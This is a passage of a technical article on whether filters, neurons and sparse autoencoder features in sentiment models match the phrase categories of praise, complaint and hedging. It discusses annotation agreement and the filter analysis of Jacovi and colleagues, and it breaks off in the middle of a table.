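# Do feature detectors in sentiment models match linguistic categories?

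## Feature detectors, phrase categories and the claim that they match

A sentiment model is a program that labels a text as positive or negative. In the product review "Great screen, but the battery might be a problem," a human reader finds praise, then a complaint softened by the hedge "might." The model returns a single label for the whole review. To produce that label, it computes many intermediate values, some of which are high for certain phrases and low for others. Do any of these values rise for praise in general, or for complaints, or for hedges?

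A *feature detector* is any quantity inside a model that is high for some inputs and low for others. Its value on a given input is its *activation*, and the phrases that push the activation above a chosen threshold form its *firing set*. A *phrase category*, such as praise, complaint or hedging, is a class of phrases that people define with a written rule. If firing sets matched phrase categories, one could explain a prediction in ordinary terms, for example by saying that a review was classified as negative because it contains a hedged complaint about the battery. One reason to doubt that they match is that sentiment models are trained only to get polarity right, so nothing in the training directly separates praise from whatever else goes with a positive label. Hedging also has no polarity of its own, since "might be a problem" and "might be the best phone of the year" are both hedges.

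### From words to a label

The computation starts from a table that assigns each word a vector (a list of numbers), called the word's *embedding*. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, used vectors of 300 numbers that other researchers had fitted to 100 billion words of Google News. In some versions of his model, training on movie reviews adjusted these vectors. Before this training, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good", presumably because the two words can fill the same positions in a sentence. Afterwards, its four nearest neighbours were "terrible", "horrible", "lousy" and "stupid".

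Summing the word vectors of a sentence would allow a crude guess at its polarity, but the sum ignores word order. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015), a textbook-style introduction by Yoav Goldberg, illustrates this with a sentence that calls something "not good" but "quite bad". Swapping "good" and "bad" reverses the meaning but leaves the sum unchanged. N-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, capture the difference because they preserve which word is next to "not".

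A convolutional neural network (CNN) for text scores every n-gram with a set of *filters*. In the notation of Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, the common one-layer version works as follows on a text whose words have the embeddings $\mathbf{w}_1,\dots,\mathbf{w}_n$:

$$\mathbf{u}_i=[\mathbf{w}_i;\dots;\mathbf{w}_{i+\ell-1}],\qquad F_{ij}=\langle \mathbf{u}_i,\mathbf{f}_j\rangle$$

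$$p_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\max_i F_{ij}\big),\qquad \mathbf{o}=\mathrm{softmax}(W\mathbf{p})$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_i$ strings together the embeddings of the $\ell$ words that start at position $i$. The filter $\mathbf{f}_j$ is a list of weights of the same length, and its score for the n-gram is the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. For each filter the maximum keeps only the best-scoring n-gram in the text, wherever it stands, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. $W$ has one row per label and one column per filter, so the score of a label is a weighted sum of the $p_j$, which softmax converts into a probability. (Kim also adds a constant to each filter's scores. It is the same for every n-gram, so it has no effect on which of them the filter ranks highest.)

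With the comma counted as a word, the phone review has ten words and therefore eight trigrams, from "great screen ," to "be a problem". Suppose a filter gives "great screen ," a score of 3 and all the others less. Then the filter's $p_j$ is 3, and it contributes $3\,(W_{+j}-W_{-j})$ to the positive label's lead over the negative one. Every filter's contribution is calculated this way and traces back to one n-gram, which helps explain why people hoped to name the filters and use them to explain the model's decisions.

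The hedge in "might be a problem" is already difficult for trigram filters, though, because the phrase is four words long and no trigram contains both the hedge and the word it hedges. A network with only trigram filters has to score "might be a" and "be a problem" separately and add the results, so "might be a" adds the same amount before "problem" as before "masterpiece". Wider filters can do better. Kim's networks had 100 filters for each of the widths three, four and five, and the versions with adjusted word vectors classified 87.2% and 88.1% of sentences correctly on a standard two-label set of movie reviews, which was a strong result in 2014.

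### Neurons, directions and sparse features

Transformers have since replaced text CNNs. A transformer passes each word or word fragment through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector $h$ of activations for each position in the text. That vector can depend on distant words, so a detector's firing set no longer consists of n-grams of one fixed length.

The simplest detector in such a model is a *neuron*. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one of the intermediate dimensions of a transformer's feed-forward layer, and says it fires when its activation is positive. In older networks, any single hidden unit is also called a neuron. A *direction* is a vector $v$ in the space of activations. Projecting an activation vector $h$ onto $v$, $a=\langle h,v\rangle/\lVert v\rVert$, gives a detector that draws on many coordinates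 at once.

One way to obtain a direction is to subtract averages. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) took 7,417 texts, each labeled with one of eight emotions. For each emotion, they averaged a model's activations over the texts with that label and subtracted the mean of the other seven emotions' averages. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a single direction for polarity in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and neurons whose output feeds into it. One of these neurons seems to activate on "however" or "on the other hand" when something negative came before, and another activates on negative words after a contracted "not". These patterns are narrower than polarity and closer to the constructions a linguist would list, although the researchers call the examples anecdotal.

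Many neurons are hard to name because they are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. The usual explanation is superposition. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a model must represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it cannot give each concept its own neuron and instead represents each one as a direction that spans several. For example, two neurons could represent three concepts, with praise along $(1,0)$, complaint along $(0,1)$ and hedging along $(0.7,0.7)$. The first neuron is active for praise and hedging, and the second for complaint and hedging, so neither can be named after a single concept. This scheme works as long as the concepts seldom occur together, because praise and complaint at the same position give $(1,1)$, which is indistinguishable from a strong hedge.

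Neurons with a single meaning can sit in the same layer as polysemantic ones, and may be reserved for the model's most frequent or important features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) notes that single neurons may be polysemantic even in a network with random weights, so a polysemantic neuron does not prove that training packed concepts together for efficiency.

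A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. Researchers freeze the model they want to study, collect its activations, and train a second network on them with an encoder and a decoder:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d$$

The encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list $z$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from it. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

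The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so most entries of $z$ are zero on any given input. Each entry of $z$ is a *sparse feature*, or latent, and its column in $W_d$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application to language models, used this kind of penalty and a single weight matrix for both the encoder and decoder. Later designs replace the penalty with other rules, such as a fixed number of active latents per input.

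In the toy case above, we would ideally get three latents, one each for praise, complaint and hedging. But the training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not meaning, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. Researchers therefore have to check separately whether training recovered the structure they were looking for.

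### Readable, specialised, used

The sentence "this model has a complaint detector" can mean three different things. It can mean that complaint is *readable*, so that someone can recover from the activations whether a phrase is a complaint, typically by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the activations as its input. It can mean that one detector, or a small group, is *specialised*, with high activation on complaints and low activation on other phrases. Or it can mean that the model *uses* the detector, so that its predictions depend on it. People easily move from one claim to the next, but the truth of one does not guarantee the next.

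A probe can read a category from a model even when no single detector specialises in it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two ways this happens in SAEs. In feature splitting, training distributes one concept over several latents. In feature absorption, a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give the example of a "math" latent that stays inactive on a passage of algebra because an "algebra" latent is active there and sparsity discourages activating both. A complaint latent could be inactive on "the battery died" for the same reason, if there were a separate latent for battery trouble. Someone who watched only the complaint latent would then miss the complaint, although a probe with access to all the latents would still find it.

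Some units do specialise, and the best-known case in this field is a neuron for polarity. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in a corpus of 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels. One unit came to track sentiment, and a threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB movie reviews correctly, against 92.88% for a classifier with access to all 4,096 units. This accuracy shows only how well the researchers could classify reviews with the unit. To test whether the network itself depended on the unit, they held it at +1 or −1 while the network generated text, and the reviews came out mostly positive or mostly negative accordingly.

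That dependence can be missing. The CNN equations give the plainest example. Suppose filter $j$ detects hedges perfectly and responds to nothing else, but its two output weights are equal, $W_{+j}=W_{-j}$. Its contribution to the positive label's lead is then zero for every text, so it has no influence on any prediction. This can be harder to spot in transformers. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which one component of a direction correlates with the concept but has no connection to the output.

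Models also commonly use detectors that do not specialise in one kind of phrase. In a CNN for Yelp reviews, Jacovi and colleagues found a filter that counted towards the positive label and whose high-scoring n-grams fell into two groups. Phrases like "was super intriguing" made up 83% of them, and the other 17% began with "go wrong" (as in "can't go wrong").

Khan and colleagues measured how well polarity can be read from their eight emotion directions and how much the model uses them, in two small open language models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They projected tweets onto the directions and gave a probe only the resulting eight numbers. The probe got the polarity right for 88.66% of tweets with the smaller model and 90.70% with the larger. They then removed the emotion component from the activations. This reduced the accuracy of the models' own answers by 2.39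 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.10 for the larger, beyond the loss from removing random components of matched size. For movie-review sentences, the extra loss was 0.66 and 0.57 points, and no effect was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These were exploratory tests on 600 texts each. The effect on tweets looks real, but it is much smaller than a probe accuracy near 90% would suggest.

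### Where the claim comes from

Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2014), in *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences*, described the trained weights of a filter as "a linguistic feature detector that learns to recognise a specific class of n-grams". Unlike the one-layer CNN above, their network had two convolutional layers and kept several of the highest scores per filter instead of one. Each first-layer detector worked on only one coordinate of the word embeddings, with seven weights for the seven words of a 7-gram. With 48 coordinates and six sets of filters, the first layer had 288 detectors. They trained the network on movie-review sentences (86.8% accuracy with two labels). For each detector, they then ranked all the 7-grams in the validation and test sets by activation. They printed the top five 7-grams for four of the 288 detectors.

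One list contains only praise, such as "lovely comedic moments and several fine performances", and a second is negative. The other two contain n-grams built around "not", which the paper treats as negating sentiment, and "too", which it treats as strengthening it. Kalchbrenner and colleagues also mention detectors for "all", "or", "with...that" and "as...as", and conclude that the detectors pick up patterns of syntactic, semantic or structural significance. They do not report how many of the remaining detectors had a recognisable theme.

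The textbook version came soon after, in Goldberg's *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing*. Goldberg wrote that "ideally" each dimension will specialise in a particular sort of predictor, and the maximum will then pick out the most important predictor of each sort. In 2018, Jacovi and colleagues, including Goldberg, described a version without that qualifier as common wisdom. In this version, each filter specialises in one family of closely related n-grams, such as "had no issues", "had zero issues" and "had no problems". They tested the claim and found that filters often respond to several families.

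Top-ranked examples are a natural source for such a belief, but they can fit more than one description of a detector. All five entries in the 2014 list for "too" read as complaints of excess, such as too dull, too slow and too predictable. A detector for the word "too" would fit them, but so would a detector for complaints about excess, or one for negative phrases in general that favours that word. In fact, one of the five, the 7-gram with "too dull and pretentious", is also in the top five of the negative detector. Deciding between these readings would require an example of "too" in a compliment, or a complaint of excess that avoids the word, and the list has neither. The "not" list is a little more informative because it contains both "n't have any huge laughs in its" and "n't stop me from enjoying much of", which share the negation but differ in polarity.

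A label based on top examples can also be too narrow. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes a neuron that researchers had identified as a "horse racing" neuron. New contexts, written to test it, showed that it responded to racing in general. A ranking of n-grams by activation contains no information about output weights, so it cannot show that the model uses the detector.

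The practice continued after the architecture changed. In the standard pipeline that Feldhus and Kopf describe, a large language model receives the texts that most strongly activate a neuron or sparse feature and writes the label. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label weak evidence if it is based only on selected activating examples. They say a description should at least predict activation on unseen positive and negative examples, and preferably on hard negatives, which are phrases chosen to resemble the category without belonging to it.

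Tian and colleagues measured how often a feature fails to activate on texts similar to its activating examples, which the examples alone cannot show. For features of a large SAE on Google's Gemma 2 2B, they had a language model write ten new texts resembling each feature's activating examples and counted how many activated the feature. Human judges, who did not know which texts were generated, rated 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, close to the 83% for genuine ones. Most features did well. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) activated on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. The researchers had already excluded rare features and those that stopped activating on shortened versions of their own examples.

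## Defining praise, complaint and hedging so that annotators agree

People can use a description such as "responds to complaints" to predict activations on new phrases only if they can tell which phrases are complaints. The category's written rule therefore has to be clear enough that two people who apply it separately pick out mostly the same phrases. Praise, complaint and hedging need different kinds of rule. Praise is a favourable evaluation. A complaint is a speech act, which is something a person does by speaking or writing, and it may contain no negative word. Hedging weakens the writer's commitment to a claim, whether the claim is favourable or not.

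### Praise

Praise is harder to annotate because it doesn't always include a word like "great". Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, give examples of positive sentences without one. "It had a pool" is positive because hotel guests want a pool, and "It was 2 minutes from the beach" would be negative if "minutes" were changed to "hours". A sentence can also contain "great" without being praise. "They said it would be great", a puzzle sentence from Potts's lecture slides *Sentiment analysis*, leaves the writer's own opinion open until the writer adds whether the others were right.

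An annotation rule has to settle such cases. One workable rule counts a phrase as praise if the writer states a favourable judgement of something, so "a lovely pool" qualifies and "it had a pool" does not. A list of positive words is a poor substitute for a rule, and the lists do not always agree even on single words. Potts compared five of them. Four disagreed with one another on about 3% of their shared words at most, but the fifth, SentiWordNet, disagreed with each of the others on 23% to 27%. (SentiWordNet gives numerical scores, which Potts had to convert into labels, and this may account for part of the gap.)

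### Complaint

*Automatically Identifying Complaints in Social Media* (Preoțiuc-Pietro, Găman and Aletras, 2019) defines a complaint as text that "presents a state of affairs which breaches the writer's favorable expectation." The definition comes from the linguists Olshtain and Weinbach (1987).

By this rule, a customer who writes that a necklace ordered over a week ago still hasn't arrived is complaining, although the message expresses no negative sentiment towards the shop. A tweet that opens with "I love Boots!" and goes on to regret a price rise for men is also a complaint. "You suck" is negative but not a complaint, since it doesn't indicate what the writer had expected.

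Two of the researchers, both experienced annotators, practised on 100 tweets and then separately labeled 1,971 others, all sent to customer-service accounts that had replied. They found 1,232 complaints. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.731, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

Existing sentiment models are only moderately good at finding complaints, which suggests that complaining is not the same as being negative. Preoțiuc-Pietro and colleagues tested five of these models, using each model's output as the input to a small classifier. They scored the results by F1, averaged over complaints and non-complaints. For each class, F1 combines the share of items given that label that belong to the class with the share of items in the class that were given the label. The best sentiment model reached 60 out of 100, compared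 with 39.1 for always guessing the more common class and 78 for a classifier given all their linguistic features, including the words themselves.

Some of that advantage probably comes from topic. "Service", "customer" and "website" were among the words most typical of complaints, and they would be rarer in the 1,478 random tweets that were also in the test data, apparently as non-complaints. But "not", "still" and "can't" were also typical of complaints, and ordinary words for negative emotion were not among the most distinctive. *An Iterative Approach for Identifying Complaint Based Tweets in Social Media Platforms* (2020) reports a similar result for tweets about transport, where the best sentiment model had an F1 of 0.63 and a model based on word counts did better.

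### Hedging

Two annotated collections of hedges come from a 2010 competition, described in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010). Farkas and colleagues credit the term "hedging" to the linguist George Lakoff (1972) and treat hedges as signs that writers do not or cannot back up their statements with facts. Typical cues are "may", "suggest", "likely" and "or". A cue can also be a whole phrase, as when a medical report says a finding "raises the question of cystitis", although neither "raises" nor "question" expresses doubt on its own.

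In the biological texts, the annotators marked both the cue and its *scope*, the stretch of text that the cue makes uncertain. They marked the shortest possible cue and the longest possible scope, so that deleting the scope would usually leave only facts. For sentiment, scope determines which judgement is weakened. In "great screen, but the battery might be a problem", the scope of "might" covers only the complaint, so the praise is not weakened.

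The biological part has 14,541 training sentences and 5,003 test sentences, 790 of which contain a hedge. The Wikipedia part has 11,111 training sentences (2,484 uncertain) and 9,634 test sentences (2,234 uncertain). Two linguists annotated everything independently, and a chief annotator resolved their differences. Farkas and colleagues do not report how often the two linguists agreed, so readers cannot tell whether people could apply the definition consistently.

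The Wikipedia part is also a questionable guide to hedging in reviews, because its annotators were looking for "weasel words", which present an opinion without a source. The listed cues include "excellent", "legendary" and "best". Annotators marked these words only where the context did not justify them, but a detector that responds to praise could still score well against these labels and be mistaken for a hedge detector. Wikipedia was also harder for the competing systems, whose best F1 for finding uncertain sentences was 60.2 there and 86.4 on the biological articles. *You should probably read this* (2024) still reports a best score of only 67.52 for Wikipedia.

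Reviewers also use words from the 2010 cue lists, such as "would", when they are not in doubt. One sentence type in Barnes and colleagues' annotation scheme covers cases like the guest who "would have loved the room" had it been bigger. The same scheme has a separate label for "reducers" such as "kind of", as in "It was kind of bad", where the writer is sure of the judgement and only makes it milder. Preoțiuc-Pietro and colleagues, in contrast, list "somewhat" as a hedge, among the expressions people use to complain more politely. Annotators therefore need a rule that specifies whether hedging covers degree as well as commitment. If it covers only commitment, they would label "might be bad" as a hedge but not "somewhat bad".

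### Words that reverse polarity

Polanyi and Zaenen (2006), in *Contextual Valence Shifters*, argued that adding up the attitudes of individual words often gives the wrong result, because context changes those attitudes. "Not" is the obvious *valence shifter*, but ordinary verbs can be shifters too. Schulder (2019) opens his doctoral thesis on the subject by remarking that alleviating pain is good and abandoning hope is bad. Shifters matter for all three categories because writers can use them to build criticism from positive words and praise from negative ones.

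Barnes and colleagues studied how often sentiment classifiers fail on shifters and similar constructions. They trained four classifiers on each of six English datasets and collected the 1,113 test sentences that all four got wrong. The strongest classifier was BERT, an early transformer. They judged the dataset's own label incorrect in 277 of these sentences, about a quarter, which left 836 genuine errors. They annotated the sentences for 18 phenomena and marked negation in 97, other shifters in 50, modality (such as "would have") in 38 and reducers in 13. They give no agreement figure for these labels.

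In one comparison of sentences containing a negation, the negation did not apply to the sentiment words in 80% of the correctly classified sentences, compared with 25% of the incorrectly classified ones. Classifiers that mostly ignore negation would produce this pattern, so a model could contain a filter that responds to "not" and still handle "not" badly.

Barnes and colleagues also retrained BERT on a movie-review dataset using polarity labels for every phrase, 155,019 in all, instead of for 8,544 whole sentences. Accuracy on the hard sentences rose from 23.0% to 31.1%, and on those with negation from 23.9% to 38.6%. The comparison favors the retrained model, because 361 of the 836 hard sentences came from that same dataset and were selected from those the original model got wrong. Even so, accuracy on sentences with other shifters fell from 33.3% to 24.4%, a difference of only four or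 five sentences.

### Two requirements for a category

Wang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, propose two requirements for any named feature of a text. Two annotators who have only the written definition must agree on where the feature applies, with a kappa of at least 0.70. The feature also must not restate the label that the model predicts, and the paper's test for this is the correlation between the feature's yes-or-no values and the label. For example, "mentions sports terminology" is easy to apply but explains very little about why a classifier put an article under sports.

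A careless definition of complaint can fail the requirement about labels. Preoțiuc-Pietro and colleagues criticise Zhou and Ganesan (2016), who studied Yelp reviews and defined a complaint as a "sentence with negative connotation with supplemental information". A detector for complaints in that sense would be hard to distinguish from one for negative polarity. Defining complaint by breached expectation avoids this problem because it excludes "You suck" and includes the polite customer's complaint about the missing necklace.

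Kappa compares the agreement two annotators reach with the agreement they would reach by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of phrases on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own rate of "yes" but assigned the labels at random. Suppose two people apply a definition of hedging to 200 phrases. Both answer yes for 40 phrases and no for 130. For 15 phrases only the first answers yes, and for another 15 only the second does. They agree on 170 phrases, so $p_o=0.85$. Each answered yes for 55 phrases, or 27.5%, which gives

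$$p_e=0.275^2+0.725^2\approx 0.601,\qquad \kappa\approx\frac{0.85-0.601}{1-0.601}\approx 0.62 .$$

The definition misses the 0.70 threshold despite 85% agreement, because random labels at the same rates would agree on 60% of phrases. To pass with the same rates of "yes", the annotators would have to reduce their disagreements from 30 to 22 (24 would give 0.699). The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only 200 phrases. A standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval from about 0.50 to 0.75, so a second sample could well put the same definition above the threshold.

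Kappa also depends on how common the category is. If the two annotators had agreed on yes for 85 phrases and on no for another 85, with the same 30 disagreements, $p_e$ would be 0.5 and kappa 0.70.

### From kappa to an error rate

Wang and colleagues relate kappa to the annotators' error rate. They assume that each phrase has a correct label under the definition, and that each annotator reports the opposite label with probability $\eta$, which is the same for both annotators and for phrases inside and outside the category. They also assume that, given a phrase's correct label, the two annotators err independently.

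Under these assumptions the annotators disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability $d=2\eta(1-\eta)$. Chance agreement between two annotators with the same rate of "yes" is at least one half, so

$$\kappa=1-\frac{d}{1-p_e}\;\le\;1-2d=(1-2\eta)^2,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \eta\le\frac{1-\sqrt{\kappa}}{2}$$

as long as annotators are right more often than wrong. A kappa of 0.62 thus allows an error rate of up to about 10.5%, and a kappa of 0.70 up to 8.2%.

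In the worked example, solving $2\eta(1-\eta)=0.15$ gives an error rate of 8.2%. The annotators are as accurate as those in the balanced case who reach a kappa of 0.70, but their kappa is lower because hedges are less common in their sample. The lower kappa still reflects a real problem. About 77% of the phrases are not hedges, so even a small error rate produces many false positives, and roughly 23% of each annotator's "yes" labels would be wrong. Those labels would be a poor reference for checking a hedge detector.

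The assumptions are favourable to the annotators. People tend to mislabel the same hard phrases, and these shared errors count as agreement, which raises kappa without making the labels more accurate. Annotators are also probably more likely to miss a subtle hedge like "or" than to mark a hedge that isn't there, in which case the error rate is higher inside the category than outside it.

### People agree less than language models do

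Wang and colleagues used language models as annotators to find features automatically. In their system, one model compares texts with opposite labels and proposes features with written definitions. Two other models apply each definition separately, and the system keeps a feature only if the two agree with a kappa of at least 0.70 and the feature improves prediction. Wang and colleagues ran the system on ten classification tasks of 1,000 texts each, ranging from news topics and loan applications to sarcasm and deceptive reviews, and compared it with an existing method in which a single model both proposes and applies the concepts.

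They then had 232 people check the results. Thirty-eight rated how much each feature gave away the answer, and they judged the new system's features less revealing than the older method's on all ten tasks. The other 194 applied the definitions for the sarcasm task and one of the news tasks (recognising science and technology articles), with at least three people per feature and 25 texts each. Average kappa between people was 0.69 for sarcasm and 0.68 for news, against 0.27 and 0.45 for the older method. The screened definitions were much clearer, but average agreement between people was still slightly below the threshold.

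Even those averages probably overstate how well annotators would agree on praise, complaint and hedging, because many of the features were surface patterns, such as "contains a final game score", that a program can check by matching text. Five features in the science and technology task required understanding the text and had enough human ratings to compare. For these, kappa was 0.75 between the two language models and 0.39 between people.

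Wang and colleagues take this gap as a sign that language models trained on similar text share blind spots. Selection may explain part of it, since the system kept these features because two language models agreed on them. The older method's nine concepts for that task were not screened this way, and agreement on them was similar for both groups, about 0.42 between models and 0.45 between people. Five features are too few to settle the size of the gap, but they are a good reason to have people, and not only a pair of language models, test a definition of praise or hedging.

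Training may matter as much as the definition. The kappa of 0.731 for complaints came from two researchers who had worked on the definition together and practised beforehand, while Wang and colleagues recruited strangers online. In *SENTECON* (Lin and Morency, 2023), six raters, also online, rated how strongly each of 100 lines of television dialogue expressed each of 52 categories from a dictionary used in psychology. Their average intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for graded ratings, was 0.686. This is not directly comparable with kappa, but it also indicates moderate agreement.

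### A test set that crosses category with polarity

Wang and colleagues switched off the requirement limiting a category's correlation with the label in their experiments, to see whether their system would avoid restating the label without it. The highest correlation they found was 0.59, just under the 0.60 limit they would have used. But even a category that occurs only in negative reviews can pass that limit if it is rare. Suppose half of a set of phrases come from negative reviews, and a category covers a share $p$ of the phrases, all of them from negative reviews. Its correlation with the label is then $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 for a category that covers a fifth of the phrases.

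A more direct check is to write phrases whose category doesn't match the polarity of the review they would appear in. The set below contains such phrases for reviews of a new phone. "Label" is the review's polarity.

| Phrase | Praise | Complaint | Hedge | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| might be the best phone of the year | yes | no | yes | positive |
| is the best phone of the year | yes | no | no | positive |
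| the battery seems to die by noon | no | yes | yes | negative |
| the battery dies by noon | no | yes | no | negative |
| still waiting for the free case you promised | no | yes | no | negative |
| very happy with the free case you promised | yes | no | no | positive |
| the speakers never disappoint | yes | no | no | positive |
| the speakers always disappoint | no | yes | no | negative |
| what an ugly phone | no | no | no | negative |
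| comes with a spare battery | no | no | no | positive |
| my last phone had a brilliant camera | yes | no | no | negative |
| my last phone died within a week | no | yes | no | positive |

The first eight phrases form pairs. Hedged praise and a hedged complaint are each paired with an unhedged version. The complaint about the case uses only neutral and positive words, most of which also appear in the phrase it is paired with. "Never disappoint" is negated criticism and differs from a complaint by one word, so a detector for the word "disappoint" would respond to both. The ugly phone does not fall short of any stated expectation, and the spare battery is a welcome fact stated without a judgement. The last two phrases are about a different phone from the one under review, so the praise appears in a negative review and the complaint in a positive one.

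Across the twelve phrases, hedging does not correlate with the label, while praise and complaint have correlations of about 0.51 in opposite directions. A detector that tracked only the label would be active on four of the five praise phrases, but also on the spare battery and the phone that died. A real test would need many phrases of each type, written by several people, and annotators who do not know the review's label. The annotators should also apply the rules to difficult cases, such as "The battery might be a problem." This phrase is clearly hedged, but annotators could reasonably disagree on whether a problem that may not exist has breached anyone's expectation.

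## Finding what the filters of a convolutional sentiment model respond to

To compare a filter with a phrase category, one needs all the n-grams that make the filter fire, and the five or ten best-scoring ones are only some of these. Jacovi and colleagues therefore looked at every n-gram that scores high enough to matter. They used three collections of reviews, each split evenly between positive and negative texts: about 10,000 sentences and snippets about movies, 225,000 reviews of electronics and 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses. Their networks had 10 or 50 filters, each covering two to four words.

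### A class and a threshold for each filter

The procedure first assigns each filter to the class for which it has the larger output weight. In a two-label model, filter $j$ is positive if $W_{+j}>W_{-j}$ and negative if $W_{+j}<W_{-j}$.

The filter also needs a threshold, because taking the maximum always returns some n-gram, even if nothing in the text suits the filter. For example, a negative filter returned "looking and offers" from an electronics review that praises a product that "fits perfectly" and "offers good protection". Jacovi and colleagues call such n-grams accidental. They assume that each filter has a score below which its n-grams are accidental and don't affect the prediction.

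To find that score, they ran the network on many texts and recorded each filter's pooled value $p_j$ (its best score in the text) and the label that the network predicted. The *purity* of a threshold $t$ is the share of texts at or above it whose predicted label is the filter's own class $c_j$:

$$\text{purity}_j(t)=\frac{\#\{\text{texts with } p_j\ge t \text{ and predicted label } c_j\}}{\#\{\text{texts with } p_j\ge t\}}$$

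They used the lowest threshold with a purity of at least 0.75. Suppose a positive filter has pooled values of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 on eight reviews, and the network labels the reviews with values 8, 7, 5 and 2 as positive. At a threshold of 5, four reviews remain and three of them are positive, so the purity is 0.75. At 4, the purity falls to three in five, and it stays below 0.75 at every lower threshold. The filter's threshold is therefore 5.

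Jacovi and colleagues then set every pooled value below its filter's threshold to zero. On movie reviews, this removed about 44% of the values, and accuracy rose slightly. Results on electronics reviews were similar. An explanation that lists the best n-gram for every filter would therefore consist largely of n-grams the network doesn't need.

The threshold removed 99.99% of one filter's values in the movie-review network. The dataset has only about 10,000 sentences, so hardly any can have remained above the threshold. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that the filter is not useful to the model, and dropping it did no harm. But a filter that detected hedges perfectly could get the same result. Hedges occur in both positive and negative reviews, so the filter's purity would stay near one half and reach 0.75 only by chance, at its highest values, where few texts are left. The procedure is a reasonable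 way to find filters that go with polarity, but it is likely to miss a hedge detector.

High purity doesn't identify a phrase category either. Purity is the filter's precision for the label that the network predicts, and many kinds of phrase go with a positive label. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, describe a filter in a model of clothing reviews that was highly active on "my … year old", as in "my 3 year old son loves this", a pattern common in positive reviews. These n-grams form a clear category, but they refer to children's ages and don't judge the product.

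### One score for each word position

The score of an n-gram is a sum over its words. If $\mathbf{f}_j^{(k)}$ is the part of the filter that lines up with the $k$-th word of the n-gram, then

$$F_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big\langle \mathbf{w}_{i+k-1},\,\mathbf{f}_j^{(k)}\big\rangle .$$

Jacovi and colleagues call each position a slot. For one filter in the electronics model, the highest-scoring n-gram in the data is "still working perfect", whose words contribute 1.58, 1.22 and 3.62 for a total of 6.42. The filter's highest possible score is 9.0, for "saves delight invaluable", which combines the best word for each slot. On average across all the filters in this model, the best n-gram in the data scored about 30% less than the best possible combination of words.

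Part of the gap comes from words whose scores Jacovi and colleagues describe as essentially random. The second-highest-scoring word for the first slot of this filter is "crt", an old type of screen, with a score of 2.1. If "crt" rarely or never appears before words that score well in the other two slots, n-grams containing it seldom reach the maximum, so training does little to correct its score. A list of a filter's highest-scoring words can therefore be misleading. Jacovi and colleagues also point out that inserting a few unnatural n-grams into a review could push filters beyond their usual range and possibly change the prediction, though they did not test this.

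They gave two further explanations for the gap. A filter may respond to several families of n-grams, each of which scores well in different slots, or it may use a slot to keep certain words out.

To test whether a filter responds to several families of n-grams, they took the natural n-grams above its threshold and grouped them by their slot scores using mean shift, a clustering method that does not require the number of groups to be set in advance. This analysis produced the 83% and 17% groups for the Yelp filter. In the larger group, scores rise from left to right, as in "was super intriguing", which gets 1.01, 3.16 and 5.84. In the smaller group, the first two words contribute most of the score, as in "go wrong bringing", which gets 3.97, 4.12 and 1.81. The totals are 10.01 and 9.90. The output layer receives only the total, which does not indicate which kind of phrase produced it.

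It is less clear whether this filter mixes two phrase categories. On Yelp, "go wrong" nearly always follows "can't" or "won't", so an annotator who sees the whole sentence could label both groups as praise, but one who sees only "go wrong when" probably would not. The clusters separate n-grams by where their scores come from, which is not the same as separating them by meaning.

N-grams with similar meanings can also end up in different clusters. The top seven n-grams of the "still working perfect" filter include "works as good", which gets much of its score from the first slot, and "still holding strong", which has the highest second-slot score of the seven. All three are praise for a product that does its job, but clustering might well separate them, so the number of clusters would be an unreliable measure of how many meanings there are.

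### Changing one word

To find what a filter suppresses, Jacovi and colleagues took its highest-scoring n-grams and searched for low-scoring n-grams that differ from them by one word. For one positive filter in an electronics model, the results include the following.

| N-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 'm really pleased | 2.59 | 1.86 | 5.05 | 9.50 |
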